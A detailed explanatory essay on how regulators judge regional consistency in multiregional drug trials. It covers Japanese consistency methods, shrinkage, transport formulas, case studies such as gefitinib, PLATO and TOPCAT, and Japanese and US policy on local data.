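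Method 1 isn't a very accurate test of whether a drug works in Japan. By design, one in five drugs that work equally well everywhere will miss the target. If a drug works as planned elsewhere but does nothing in Japanese patients, who make up 22% of the trial, there is still about a 26% chance that the Japanese result will exceed half the overall one. So it makes sense that a miss doesn't automatically lead to rejection. If the Japanese results differ markedly from the rest, the ministry wants the company to look for the reason and may ask for another trial.

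The method also provides little evidence about safety. If half of the 90 Japanese patients take the drug and none of the 45 has a particular serious side effect, the true rate in Japan could still be about 6%.

Statisticians have adapted Method 1 to other kinds of trial. A company may need two successful trials for approval in the United States, and it could require a consistent Japanese result in each. In an example from Qing and colleagues, Japanese patients would have to make up 46.7% of participants to give an 80% chance of passing in both trials. If the company combines the Japanese patients from the two trials and checks consistency once, 15.4% is enough. For trials that measure survival, Hayashi and Itoh (2018), in *A Re-examination of Japanese Sample Size Calculation for Multi-regional Clinical Trial*, found by simulation that the usual formula tends to give too few Japanese patients,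 especially when the drug has a large effect. *RegionSizeR* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an app for planning regional sample sizes.

### Method 2: every region pointing the right way

Method 2 requires only that the effect favour the drug in every region, again with a probability of at least 80%. An effect of 1 mmHg in Japan would meet this requirement even if the overall effect were 10 mmHg. But the requirement applies to all regions, not just Japan.

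If a region has a share *f* of the patients, the chance that its result favours the drug is Φ(√*f* × (z_α + z_β)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The regions contain different patients, so their results are independent, and multiplying their chances gives the chance that every region's result favours the drug. The table shows the chances at 90% power if the drug works equally well everywhere.

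| Number of equal regions | Chance that a given region favours the drug | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 91% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 93% | 68% |
| 10 | 85% | 19% |

With ten regions, there is an 81% chance that the drug will appear worse than the control in at least one of them. Among trials that are significant overall, the chance is still about 79%. The company would need nearly four times as many patients to have an 80% chance that the drug appears better than the control in all ten.

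A negative result for one country in such a trial therefore gives its regulator very little reason to think the drug fails there. The danger is that once one region looks bad, nobody pays attention to the other nine. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Considerations for the Consistency Evaluation Based on ICH E17 Guideline*, warn of this effect in trials with many small regions and suggest pooling them or borrowing data from other regions. They also suggest funnel plots, which show how far a region's estimate is likely to stray by chance, given the region's size.

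The ministry says that Japan should have about 15% or more of the patients in a three-region trial with 90% power. If the other two regions are equal in size, the formula gives an 86% chance that all three results are positive. An 80% chance would need a Japanese share of only about 8%, but some margin is sensible because the formula can overstate the chance for yes-or-no endpoints, such as whether a patient recovers. In Qing and colleagues' example with three regions, 80% power and a one-sided 5% level, the smallest region needs 10.5% of the patients according to the formula, but 14.5% or 15.5% according to exact calculations for two pairs of recovery rates. With four regions and the same power and significance level, they find that the chance under Method 2 is at most 77%, however the company divides the patients.

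### Testing for a difference

Both Japanese methods are based on the size or direction of regional results. A more conventional approach is an interaction test, which checks whether effects differ between regions by more than chance would explain. ICH lists this test among the possible analyses but warns that it often has very low power.

The interaction test, which checks whether a drug's effect differs between regions, has low power because a difference between two estimates contains the errors of both. If a region has a share *f* of the patients, the estimated difference between its effect and the effect elsewhere has variance σ²/(*f*(1 − *f*)), where σ² is the variance of the overall estimate. For a region with a fifth of the patients, this is more than six times the overall variance. Suppose the drug works as planned elsewhere but does nothing in that region. In a trial planned for 90%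 power, the interaction test has only about a 25% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level. If the drug has half its normal effect in the region, the chance is about 10%. Raising the chance from 25% to 80% would take nearly five times as many patients.

A non-significant interaction test is weak evidence that the regions are alike. A significant result isn't conclusive evidence that they differ if the company has tested many subgroups. ICH recommends planning in advance how to explore any clinically relevant difference, starting with factors already known to vary between regions, such as disease severity or the doses of other medicines. It also asks regulators to consider whether the difference is biologically plausible and whether it appears for other endpoints and in other trials of the drug.

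Long and colleagues, most of whom work for drug companies in China, go further and argue that consistency evaluation should be descriptive, with several criteria and no formal hypothesis test. This is reasonable given how weak the tests are, but it makes it harder to say beforehand what result would count as inconsistent. A company with several criteria to choose from can also emphasise the ones it meets.

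### Shrinkage

When a region is small, its own result may be a poor estimate of the drug's effect there. ICH suggests that companies consider shrinkage estimates, which are weighted averages of the regional and overall results. Ren and Xu (2025), in *Consistency assessment and regional sample size calculation for MRCTs*, give the usual formula:

shrunken estimate = *w* × regional estimate + (1 − *w*) × overall estimate, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + s²).

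Here *s* is the standard error of the regional estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across regions. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by an estimated 10 mmHg overall but only 2 mmHg in one region, where the standard error is 4 mmHg. If τ is 2 mmHg, *w* is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the shrunken estimate is 8.4 mmHg. If τ is 4 mmHg, *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 6 mmHg. If the true effects don't vary between regions, the estimate is the overall 10 mmHg.

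This is often a better estimate than the raw 2 mmHg, which may be largely due to bad luck. According to Long and colleagues, FDA statisticians have used a related model to estimate regional effects in a large trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide. The model's weak point is τ, because a trial with three or four regions contains little information about how much effects vary. Ren and Xu caution that a common method tends to underestimate τ, which shrinks the regional results too much.

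Shrinkage can also make a consistency check almost meaningless. In the blood-pressure example, the raw regional effect is 20% of the overall one and fails Method 1, but the shrunken estimate of 8.4 mmHg passes easily. In an example from Ren and Xu where the true effects vary by 40% of the average effect, a region's shrunken estimate has at least a 96% chance of passing Method 1 for any share of the patients up to 80%. The chance is highest when the region's share is smallest, because its estimate is then borrowed almost entirely from the other regions. Ren and Xu acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive. A regulator that wants to know whether its own patients respond differently should also look at the raw result and its confidence interval.

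Allowing for real variation between regions also makes the trial larger. In the same example, a trial would need about 336 patients per group if the effect were identical everywhere. By Ren and Xu's formula, it needs about 765 per group with three equal regions, 580 with four and 404 with ten. Adding regions reduces the number of patients needed because the company is estimating an average over regions, and three is a small sample. Under Method 2, however, more regions make success less likely. A company that expects real differences between regions therefore has a good reason to include many of them, but it should expect some to show poor results.

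### When the regions have different patients

A region can show a smaller effect simply because its patients are different. Suppose a drug helps 40 in 100 patients with mild disease and 5 in 100 with severe disease, wherever they live. It helps 12 in 100 patients in a region where 80% of trial patients have severe disease, and 33 in 100 elsewhere, where only 20% do. The region fails Method 1 even though a patient with mild disease would benefit as much there as elsewhere.

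*Consistency Assessment of Regional Treatment Effect for Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (Qing, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second step for regions that fail the ordinary check. Researchers test whether the treatment effect depends on patients' characteristics in the same way inside and outside the region. If they find no difference, they reweight the region's patients to match the mix elsewhere and check again. In the example, this would raise the region's figure from 12 to 33 in 100.

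The researchers tried the method on data simulated to resemble BELIEVE, a trial of the anaemia drug luspatercept in which the effect was smaller in Asian patients. The chance of finding the Asian result consistent rose from 24% with the ordinary check to about 70% with the new one. However, the simulation assumed that the drug works equally well in Asian and other patients with the same need for transfusions. The result therefore shows that the method can detect consistency where it exists, but not that the real trial was consistent.

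In other simulations, the method rarely passed regions where the drug really worked much less well. It is still easy to rely on too much, because its second step is itself an interaction test, which can miss a lot with only 60 patients, the region's size in most of the simulations. The method also reweights for one characteristic at a time and passes the region if any of them brings the effect above half of the effect elsewhere, so a region with many recorded characteristics has many chances to pass. Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't mean that the average patient in the region benefits as much as patients elsewhere. If most patients in the region have severe disease, the drug still helps only 12 in 100.

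### How far trials follow the rules

Asano, Aoi and colleagues (2021), in *Points to Consider for Implementation of the ICH E17 Guideline*, compared 18 of E17's principles with 167 multiregional trials behind 130 drugs that Japan approved between April 2007 and March 2018. For each trial, they checked whether the company's application or the regulator's report explained how the company had dealt with each principle.

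| Principle | Trials with an explanation |
|---|---|
| Good clinical practice | 100% |
| Same dose | 98.8% |
| Consistency between Japanese and all patients | 98.8% |
| Single primary analysis | 94.6% |
| Standardised efficacy information | 52.1% |
| Standardised safety information | 49.7% |
| Number of Japanese patients | 41.3% |
| Training or validation for a subjective primary endpoint | 30.9% |

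Nearly all the companies compared the Japanese results with the overall ones, but fewer than half explained why the number of Japanese patients was large enough for a useful comparison. The figure for subjective endpoints, which covers 97 trials, is also worrying, because if doctors in different countries score symptoms differently, a difference in effect between regions may come from the scoring.

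All these drugs were approved before Japan put E17 into practice in June 2018, so the figures are a baseline and can't show whether the guideline changed anything. A company whose application lacks an explanation may also have followed the principle anyway, for example by training its investigators without mentioning the training.

More recent evidence mostly concerns pooling, which companies and regulators have been slow to adopt. EFPIA (2021), the European drug industry's association, called for full implementation of E17, including the ability to pool regions and subpopulations. In their 2026 review, Skerritt and colleagues still find uptake slower and less consistent between countries than expected. The reasons they cite include inflexible regulators, disagreement over what counts as a region, and the lack of specific examples in the guideline. They suggest that ICH write a set of questions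 and answers for E17, as it did for E5.

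## Why results differ between regions in the same trial

ICH holds that a patient's region is only a stand-in for other factors. If so, a regulator that knew those factors could work out a drug's effect in its own population without a local trial. It would need to know how well the drug works in each kind of patient and how common each kind is in that population.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is possible. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by the ages of New Yorkers. In general:

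effect in the new population = Σ_z (effect within group *z*) × (share of the new population in group *z*)

Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 10 points in severe disease and 2 points in mild disease in every region. In a region where 70% of patients have severe disease, the average benefit is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. Where only 20% do, it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. The only new data needed to estimate the average benefit in another region are the shares of its patients with severe and mild disease.

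The formula requires the effect within each group to be the same in both places, and it requires investigators to know which *z* matters and to have measured it. Pearl and Bareinboim show what can go wrong if investigators never recorded age and used language skill as a proxy. New Yorkers with a given level of skill might be older than people in Los Angeles with the same skill, and so respond differently to the treatment. Or the two cities might have the same mix of ages, with New Yorkers learning languages younger, in which case the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment. The data on skill can look identical in both cases, so investigators can't choose the right formula from statistics alone and also have to know why the populations differ.

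The simple formula also fails if the treatment changes *z*, for example when *z* is a patient's cholesterol level during a trial of a cholesterol drug. The weights then have to reflect how the drug changes cholesterol in the new population.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams in which the researcher marks every mechanism that might differ between the trial population and the new one. If the researcher marks them all, the trial provides no information about the new population. A regulator that suspected a difference in every ethnic factor on E5's list would likewise learn nothing about its own population from a foreign trial.

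Regional results can differ because of biology, medical practice, the conduct of the trial or chance. The formula can adjust for biology and medical practice if someone has measured the right factor. It can't correct for poor conduct, which distorts the measured effects. A difference due to chance needs no correction.

### Biology: gefitinib

Gefitinib, the lung-cancer drug that caused fatal lung disease in Japan, also seemed to work better there. In its early trials, tumours shrank in 28% of Japanese patients and 9–12% of other patients, according to *Emerging ethnic differences in lung cancer therapy*.

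The ISEL trial compared gefitinib with placebo in 1,692 patients who had already had chemotherapy. *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.02). A hazard ratio is roughly the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the drug. In patients of Asian origin the ratio was 0.66 (0.48 to 0.91), and their median survival was 9.5 months on gefitinib and 5.5 on placebo, according to *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy*. People who had never smoked had almost the same ratio, 0.67 (0.49 to 0.92), a hint that ancestry might not be the cause of the difference.

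The FDA gave gefitinib accelerated approval in 2003, mainly because it shrank tumours. After the ISEL trial, the agency restricted the drug to patients in clinical trials and those already benefiting from it, as *Clinical Efficacy and Toxicity of Anti-EGFR Therapy in Common Cancers* describes.

By then there was a better explanation. In 2004, two groups of researchers reported that patients who responded well had mutations in their tumours' gene for EGFR, the receptor that gefitinib blocks. The IPASS trial, which began in 2006, showed how much this mattered. It compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 East Asian patients who smoked little or not at all. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients* reports the share of patients whose tumours responded:

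| EGFR mutation | Gefitinib | Chemotherapy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 71.2% | 47.3% | +23.9 points |
| Absent | 1.1% | 23.5% | −22.4 points |

All these patients lived in East Asia, so region can't explain the difference between the rows.

According to *Recent advances of novel targeted therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, 59.7% of patients with testable tumours had a mutation. With that share, the transport formula gives gefitinib an average advantage of about 5 percentage points in response rate. In a region where 10% of patients had a mutation, chemotherapy would be ahead by about 18 points. The two treatments would be equal if 48% had one. The formula predicts a 43% response rate for gefitinib, which matches the rate in the whole trial. It predicts 38% for chemotherapy, but the actual rate was 32%, perhaps because patients with testable tumours weren't typical of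 the rest.

An average over patients with and without the mutation can be misleading even within one region. IPASS gave a hazard ratio of 0.74 (0.65 to 0.85) for death or worsening of the cancer, a moderate benefit from gefitinib on average. But patients on gefitinib were doing worse than those on chemotherapy at three months, about the same at six and better at twelve. This pattern would be expected if, on gefitinib, the cancer progressed soon in patients without the mutation and later in those with it.

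A local bridging study that measured tumour response would probably have found the regional difference. With response rates of 28% and 10%, two groups of 100 patients have about a 90% chance of showing a significant difference. A study of blood levels would have missed it, because the difference is in the tumour. Neither study would have shown why the regions differed. A regulator that knew only that the drug worked better in Asian patients might have approved it for them and refused it to everyone else. Many Asian patients would then have taken a drug that was worse for them than chemotherapy, and patients elsewhere with the mutation would not have received it. In 2015 the FDA approved gefitinib again, for patients with particular EGFR mutations, regardless of ancestry.

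Smoking history would have been a poor substitute for the genetic test, because it predicts benefit only because non-smokers are more likely to have the mutation. If non-smokers in another country have the mutation less often, the benefit measured in East Asian non-smokers won't apply to non-smokers there.

### Medical practice: ticagrelor

Ticagrelor and clopidogrel both stop platelets from forming clots. The PLATO trial compared them in 18,624 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or a related condition. According to *A new paradigm shift in antithrombotic therapy*, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% of those on clopidogrel died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke within a year, a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.77 to 0.92).

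*The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program* reports the reverse order in the United States, with 11.9% on ticagrelor and 9.5% on clopidogrel (p = 0.15). The ratio is about 1.25, and the p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.7. The American result alone doesn't show that ticagrelor was worse, but it fits badly with the 16% reduction in the whole trial.

*Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region* (Mahaffey, 2011) describes how two groups of statisticians independently investigated why the results differed between regions. They ruled out systematic errors in the conduct of the trial. They could not rule out chance, since there was a 32% probability that at least one of the four planned regions would favour clopidogrel. But that figure includes even the slightest reversal. The test for a difference between regions gave p = 0.045, which is only a little harder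 to dismiss as chance because there were so many subgroup analyses.

Of the 37 factors examined, only aspirin dose explained much of the difference. Patients in both groups usually also took aspirin, and 53.6% of those in the United States took 300 mg a day or more, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Among Americans on these high doses, the hazard ratio for ticagrelor was 1.62 (0.99 to 2.64). Among those taking 100 mg or less, it was 0.73 (0.40 to 1.33), close to the result in the rest of the world.

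This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Comparing the two American ratios gives a p-value of about 0.04, and one or two of 37 factors would probably reach that level by chance. Outside the United States, patients on low doses of aspirin also did better on ticagrelor, but only 1.7% of patients there, fewer than about 320 people, took high doses, so there was little information on high doses. Doctors also chose the aspirin dose and could change it during the trial, for instance after a patient bled, so the dose is a *z* that the treatment might affect. Mahaffey's analysis partly allows for this by relating the dose at eight time points to later outcomes.

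The FDA approved ticagrelor with the agency's most prominent kind of warning, against taking the drug with more than 100 mg of aspirin a day, according to *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups*. In terms of the transport formula, the FDA changed the shares by telling American doctors to move their patients into the low-dose aspirin group, where the drug seemed to work. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, since low-dose aspirin was already normal elsewhere and patients would lose little by taking it if the American result was due to chance.

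Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes TC4, a Canadian trial in which patients on ticagrelor had similar outcomes to those on clopidogrel. But TC4 took place at a single centre, and its main analysis used PLATO's North American results as its prior, so it is not an independent check on them. The review also mentions that North American patients may respond differently to clopidogrel, which could be another reason for a smaller benefit there.

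An American bridging study would have had to be very large to find the problem. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase in events needs about 630 events, or nearly 6,000 patients at PLATO's event rates. A smaller study using a laboratory measure of clotting might have shown that ticagrelor blocks platelets normally in Americans and missed any harm from combining it with high-dose aspirin. A bridging study that copied the low aspirin doses used abroad would have removed the cause. ICH now asks companies, in its E17 guideline, to specify which other medicines and doses a trial allows and to record any regional differences and changes in dose. This costs less than finding such problems with a large bridging study.

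### Trial conduct: spironolactone

Spironolactone helps people whose hearts pump weakly. The TOPCAT trial tested it in 3,445 people with a different kind of heart failure, in which the heart pumps normally but is too stiff to fill properly. The main outcome was cardiovascular death, cardiac arrest or a hospital stay for heart failure. It occurred in 18.6% of patients on spironolactone and 20.4% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.89 (0.77 to 1.04), according to *The non-steroidal mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist finerenone and heart failure*. The trial had failed, but its two halves looked very different:

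| | Americas | Russia and Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,767 | 1,678 |
| Events per 100 patient-years on placebo | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Hazard ratio | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98) | 1.10 (0.79 to 1.51) |
| High potassium, spironolactone against placebo | 25.2% against 8.9% | 11.8% against 9.4% |
| Off the study drug at 8 months, by patients' reports | 21.7% | 7.3% |

The placebo rates are the most striking figures because the drug could not have affected them. Placebo patients in Russia and Georgia had less than a fifth as many events as those in the Americas, and died at about the same rate as the general population in their countries. Many of them probably didn't have heart failure, even though most had qualified for the trial through an earlier hospital stay for it, which should have meant a higher risk.

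Spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, so high potassium should be more common in patients on the drug. It was much more common in the Americas but hardly more common in Russia and Georgia, even though patients there reported taking more of the drug.

Years later, investigators tested stored blood for canrenone, a substance the body makes from spironolactone. In *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, De Denus, O'Meara and colleagues found none in 30% of the Russian participants, compared with 3% of those from the United States and Canada. According to a BMJ blog post, the samples came from 66 Russian and 76 North American participants who had said they were taking the drug. With so few Russian patients, the true figure for Russia could be anywhere from about 20% to 42%. MDedge's *More TOPCAT flaws back spironolactone's HFpEF efficacy* reports that canrenone levels rose with the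 reported dose in American patients but not in Russian ones. The investigators concluded that Russian patients, and probably Georgian ones, had taken less spironolactone than they reported.

Missed tablets can't account for the whole difference. If 30% of patients took nothing and the rest got the full American benefit, the hazard ratio would rise from 0.82 to only about 0.87. Enrolling the wrong patients, or chance, would have to explain the rest of the rise to 1.10. Chance is quite possible, because the confidence interval for Russia and Georgia includes 0.82. The hazard ratio for heart-failure hospital stays was similar in the two regions, at 0.82 in the Americas and 0.76 in Russia and Georgia, although the figure for Russia and Georgia is based on only 51 patients.

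In December 2020, an FDA advisory committee discussed whether TOPCAT could support approval for this kind of heart failure. The Hospitalist reports that Marc Pfeffer, one of the trial's investigators, wanted to exclude the Russian and Georgian data because of serious misconduct. An FDA statistician replied that the treatment effects didn't differ significantly between the regions (p = 0.12), and warned against setting a precedent by removing almost half of a trial's data. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the committee, said the FDA wouldn't have considered such a request from a drug company whose trial had failed. The committee nevertheless voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, that the evidence was enough to support some use.

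Nissen's objection is serious, because people rarely search so hard for faults in a trial that succeeded. The p-value of 0.12 is a weaker argument, because interaction tests often miss real differences. Even without a test of treatment effects, the placebo event rates and the missing canrenone show that something was wrong with the Russian and Georgian data. These problems justify distrusting that half of the trial, but they don't show that the other half gives the right answer.

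A later trial, SPIRIT-HF, gives reason for caution about that. It compared spironolactone with placebo in 730 patients in four European countries. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Finds No Significant Benefit of Spironolactone in HFpEF or HFmrEF* (2026) reports 12.7 events per 100 patient-years on the drug and 10.8 on placebo. Pooling the results with those of TOPCAT's patients from the Americas also showed no significant effect. The trial was small, and just over half of the patients assigned to spironolactone stopped taking it, so a modest benefit remains possible. The placebo rate does support the view that TOPCAT's Russian and Georgian patients were unusual. The FDA has approved finerenone, a newer drug that blocks the same hormone receptor, for this kind of heart failure. Halpern's *Finerenone in Heart Failure* (2026) reports that American guidance now recommends it over others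 in its class.

A bridging study would not have uncovered TOPCAT's problem. If staff had watched a hundred Russian patients with confirmed heart failure take spironolactone, the patients' potassium would probably have risen as expected. The regulator would have concluded, perhaps correctly, that Russians respond to the drug like anyone else, but would have learned nothing about the hospitals in the trial. A larger study at those hospitals might have repeated the same faults.

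Monitoring during the trial could have helped much more. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Disparities* (2016), TOPCAT started late and then enrolled patients quickly in Russia and Georgia. By the time anyone recognised the problem, both countries had contributed a large share of the patients. Their 45 sites enrolled an average of 37 patients each, compared with 9 at each of the 188 sites in the Americas. The investigators advise checking patients' characteristics early and, as ICH also recommends, keeping one or two regions from dominating recruitment. A few early blood tests for canrenone would also have been cheap.

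### Chance: metoprolol

The MERIT-HF trial tested metoprolol, a beta-blocker, in 3,991 heart-failure patients in 14 countries. Metoprolol reduced deaths by 34%, according to *New advances in beta-blocker therapy in heart failure*. But among the 1,071 U.S. patients, the hazard ratio for death was 1.05, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.6.

Cardiologists now usually attribute the poor American result to chance. If the drug reduced deaths by 34% everywhere, a group the size of the American one would have only about a 1% chance of a result this bad. That would be persuasive evidence of a real regional difference if someone had predicted beforehand that the drug would fail in Americans. But nobody had, and a trial in 14 countries has many groups, any of which could look bad by chance.

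The case for chance depends more on other evidence that ICH recommends considering. No one has found a convincing biological reason why metoprolol would save lives in Europe but not in the United States. When the investigators counted hospital stays together with deaths, the American patients benefited much as the others did. An earlier trial of metoprolol in 383 patients had also found a 34% reduction in deaths and the need for heart transplants combined. In PLATO, by contrast, a factor that could plausibly explain the different results varied greatly between the regions.

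The FDA approved metoprolol for heart failure. According to the label, the drug appeared to have less effect on deaths in the American subgroup, and it is not known whether this difference is real or due to chance.

Even if the drug works as well in Americans as in everyone else, a new American study with another 1,071 patients would have had only about a 55% chance of showing a significant reduction in deaths, so a second disappointing result would have been nearly as likely as a reassuring one. If a regulator had required this study, half of the patients would also have had to take a placebo after a large trial had shown that the drug saves lives.

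## When regulators still demand local data

Under ICH's E5 guideline, the regulator decides whether a bridging study is needed, even for a drug that is insensitive to ethnic factors. Under the guideline's questions and answers, which the United States adopted as the FDA's *E5* (2006), the regulator also decides how much data is needed. A company that disagrees can only try to persuade the regulator.

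ICH still expects the need for bridging studies to lessen with experience, but it doesn't say how much experience is enough or ask regulators to count how often these studies confirm the foreign results. A regulator could keep that count itself and use it as a test. If 50 studies in a row had confirmed the foreign results, the failure rate would be no more than about 6%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The regulator could then reasonably stop requiring bridging studies for drugs of the same kind.

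### Japan drops its phase I requirement

From 2007, Japan's health ministry generally expected a phase I study in Japanese people before Japan joined a later global trial. It maintained this position in notices issued in 2012 and 2014. Companies could run the study in Japan or recruit people of Japanese ancestry abroad.

*Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development*, by a group of nine drug companies, covers 22 drugs for which the companies had asked the Japanese regulator to waive the Japanese Phase I study. The regulator agreed for 13 and refused for nine. It mostly agreed when the drug was unsuitable for healthy volunteers or when a drug with the same mechanism had already behaved similarly in Japanese and non-Japanese people. It refused all four requests for drugs taken by mouth. It also refused three of the nine requests for monoclonal antibodies, even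 though there is little reason to expect ethnic differences with these drugs. In eight of the nine refusals, the regulator considered the existing data insufficient, although foreign trials had found the drug acceptably safe.

A small study can work well for detecting a difference in blood levels. If levels typically vary by 30% from person to person, comparing 12 Japanese volunteers with 12 others gives about a 90% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in exposure. But the companies found such a difference in only 5 of their 74 drugs. The study works much less well for detecting side effects directly. If none of the 12 Japanese volunteers has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as 22%.

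On 25 December 2023, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reversed its presumption that a phase I study in Japanese participants must come before Japan joins a multiregional trial. Its *Basic principles for conducting phase 1 studies in Japanese* (2023) describes how small foreign companies often develop a drug abroad and consider Japan only when the confirmatory multiregional trial is about to start. If Japan needs its own phase I study first, the trial may begin without Japan, and the drug may never reach Japanese patients.

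Under the new notice, Japan can in principle join without that study. The company has to consider whether existing data can explain how well Japanese participants will tolerate the trial dose, and whether the risk is clinically acceptable or manageable. The ministry gives examples:

| Type of drug | Japanese phase I study before joining the trial |
|---|---|
| High unmet need, such as a drug for a rare disease, a serious disease that resists treatment, or children | Not needed, provided participants give informed consent |
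| Other drugs whose safety is unlikely to depend on ethnic factors | Not needed, but worth considering if Japan has many patients and there is enough time |
| Drugs with frequent serious side effects, a narrow safety margin and limited safety data | Needs more careful judgement, even if the drug also fits one of the other rows |

For drugs in the middle row, a company can support its case with animal studies, foreign trials in several races, data on similar drugs, or modelling. It need not consider a phase I study if the risk doesn't appear significantly greater in Japanese people or if the safety margin is wide, even when there are many patients and enough time to run one.

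The ministry relaxed two related rules at the same time. It now recommends comparing drug levels in the blood of Japanese and other participants before the company applies for approval, rather than before a confirmatory trial begins. It also used to want Japanese data on a drug combination before Japan joined a trial of it, with some exceptions. Now foreign data can be enough if they suggest that combining the drugs adds no risk.

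Under these changes, the confirmatory trial still includes Japanese patients, and the ministry's two methods for deciding how many to enrol still apply. The regulator can still tell a company to run a phase I study or take extra precautions with Japanese participants.

The main drawback of the new policy is that the first Japanese people to take a drug may be patients receiving the foreign dose. This would matter for a drug like eltrombopag, which raises the number of platelets in the blood. Exposure to the drug was 1.9 times higher in Japanese people, more than known biological differences can explain. The approved starting dose for one platelet disorder is 12.5 mg in Japan and 50 mg elsewhere.

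### Drug lag and drug loss

The ministry was worried about drug loss as well as drug lag. Drug loss occurs when a drug is approved abroad but nobody develops it for the Japanese market. According to *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products*, 86 drugs approved in both the United States and the European Union had not entered development in Japan by March 2023. They made up 60% of the drugs that Japan had not approved. Seventy-two of the 86 came from emerging companies, treated rare diseases or were for children.

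Japan's government aims to have development under way by fiscal 2026 for whichever of the 86 drugs the country needs. The latest progress report from the government's public-private council on drug discovery lists 38 that either need development or have already been dealt with by companies. Sixteen of the 38 have entered development, and the ministry is still assessing another 12 of the original 86. Pharma Japan's *Japan Identifies 28 New "Drug Loss" Products from 2021-23 Approvals* (2026) adds 28 drugs to the list, more than the 16 that have entered development so far, although Japan may not need all 28.

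The gap is larger in broader counts. *Study notes disparities in new drugs approved in the US and Japan* (Eglovitch, 2025) describes research by Shingo Kasahara of Keio University on drugs first approved in either country between 2005 and 2022. Almost half of those approved in the US were still unavailable in Japan at the end of 2024.

Drug lag can shrink while drug loss grows. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* (Yamada, Sato and Hirakawa, 2026) compared American approvals of cancer drugs for children with those in Japan, counting each use of a drug separately. For uses that also won approval in Japan, the median delay fell from 49 months before 2017 to 21 months afterwards. But the share with Japanese approval fell from 9 of 11 to 21 of 66. Lag alone would show a great improvement because it leaves out drugs that never arrive. This may also be why EFPIA, the European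 industry association, wrote in 2021 that new medicines were getting approved in Japan and South Korea at about the same time as elsewhere.

The fall from 82% to 32% partly reflects a change in the United States. A 2017 law made companies study many new adult cancer drugs in children, and American approvals rose sharply. Japan also approved more of these uses than before, but its increase was much smaller. Some of the recent uses may still be approved in Japan, where ten were under development at the end of 2025.

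The evidence behind the American approval also mattered. Japan had approved 21 of the 38 uses for which that evidence included a phase II trial in children, but 1 of the 14 for which it included only a phase I trial or no dedicated trial in children. Those 14 uses had little or no foreign trial evidence on efficacy in children for a bridging study to extend. Japan may have wanted more evidence than the United States did, or the companies may never have applied. Yamada and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations using approval records.

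Data rules probably explain some of Japan's drug loss, particularly among small companies, for which one more study is a larger burden, but they can't be the whole explanation. The government's own remedies include changes to drug prices, applications in English, a regulatory office in Washington and a requirement that companies try to plan for children's medicines. None of these would help much if the phase I study were the only obstacle. It's too early to judge the 2023 notice by these figures, since they mostly concern drugs whose development began under the old policy.

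### The United States asks for Americans

Since 1985, American law has allowed drug approval on foreign data alone, but only if the data apply to the American population and medical practice. The FDA has recently relied on this condition to turn down cancer drugs.

Innovent Biologics and Eli Lilly wanted to sell the antibody sintilimab for lung cancer in the United States. They had tested it for this use only in China, where regulators had approved it. The FDA refused it in 2022 and recommended another trial in several regions to show that the drug worked in American patients, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Lilly gave up its plans for American approval and its rights to the drug outside China.

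Antibodies are less likely than most drugs to act differently in different populations, so biology alone would have been a weak reason to refuse, but the FDA had wider concerns about such applications. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Improving Oncology Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2025) describes a 2022 FDA paper on the growing number of cancer applications based wholly or mainly on Chinese data. The FDA doubted that inspections could capture how much data quality varied across many hospitals. It also thought a country's past participation in multiregional trials could be a reason for confidence. That reasoning is close to E5's point about familiarity, and it mixes doubts about how investigators ran a trial with doubts about whether the result applies to Americans.

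A multiregional trial doesn't guarantee acceptance either. The STARGLO trial of glofitamab, a lymphoma drug, found a 40% reduction in deaths. But the results differed between Asian and non-Asian regions, and only 25 of the patients were American. In May 2025 the FDA's advisers voted 8 to 1 that the results did not apply to the American patients the drug was intended for, and the agency then declined to approve the application.

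Twenty-five American patients could hardly have settled the question. Even if all of them had died during the trial, with equal numbers in each group, a hazard ratio of 0.6 would have had a confidence interval from about 0.27 to 1.3, so the same 40% reduction would have been indistinguishable from no effect. The non-Asian patients as a whole were a more useful guide, but advisers noted possible imbalances between the patients being compared.

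The FDA can approve a drug even when few of the trial patients were American. In two trials of belantamab mafodotin, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, fewer than 5% of patients were American. The FDA raised this as a concern, and its advisers weren't satisfied that the company had found the right doses, but the agency still approved the application.

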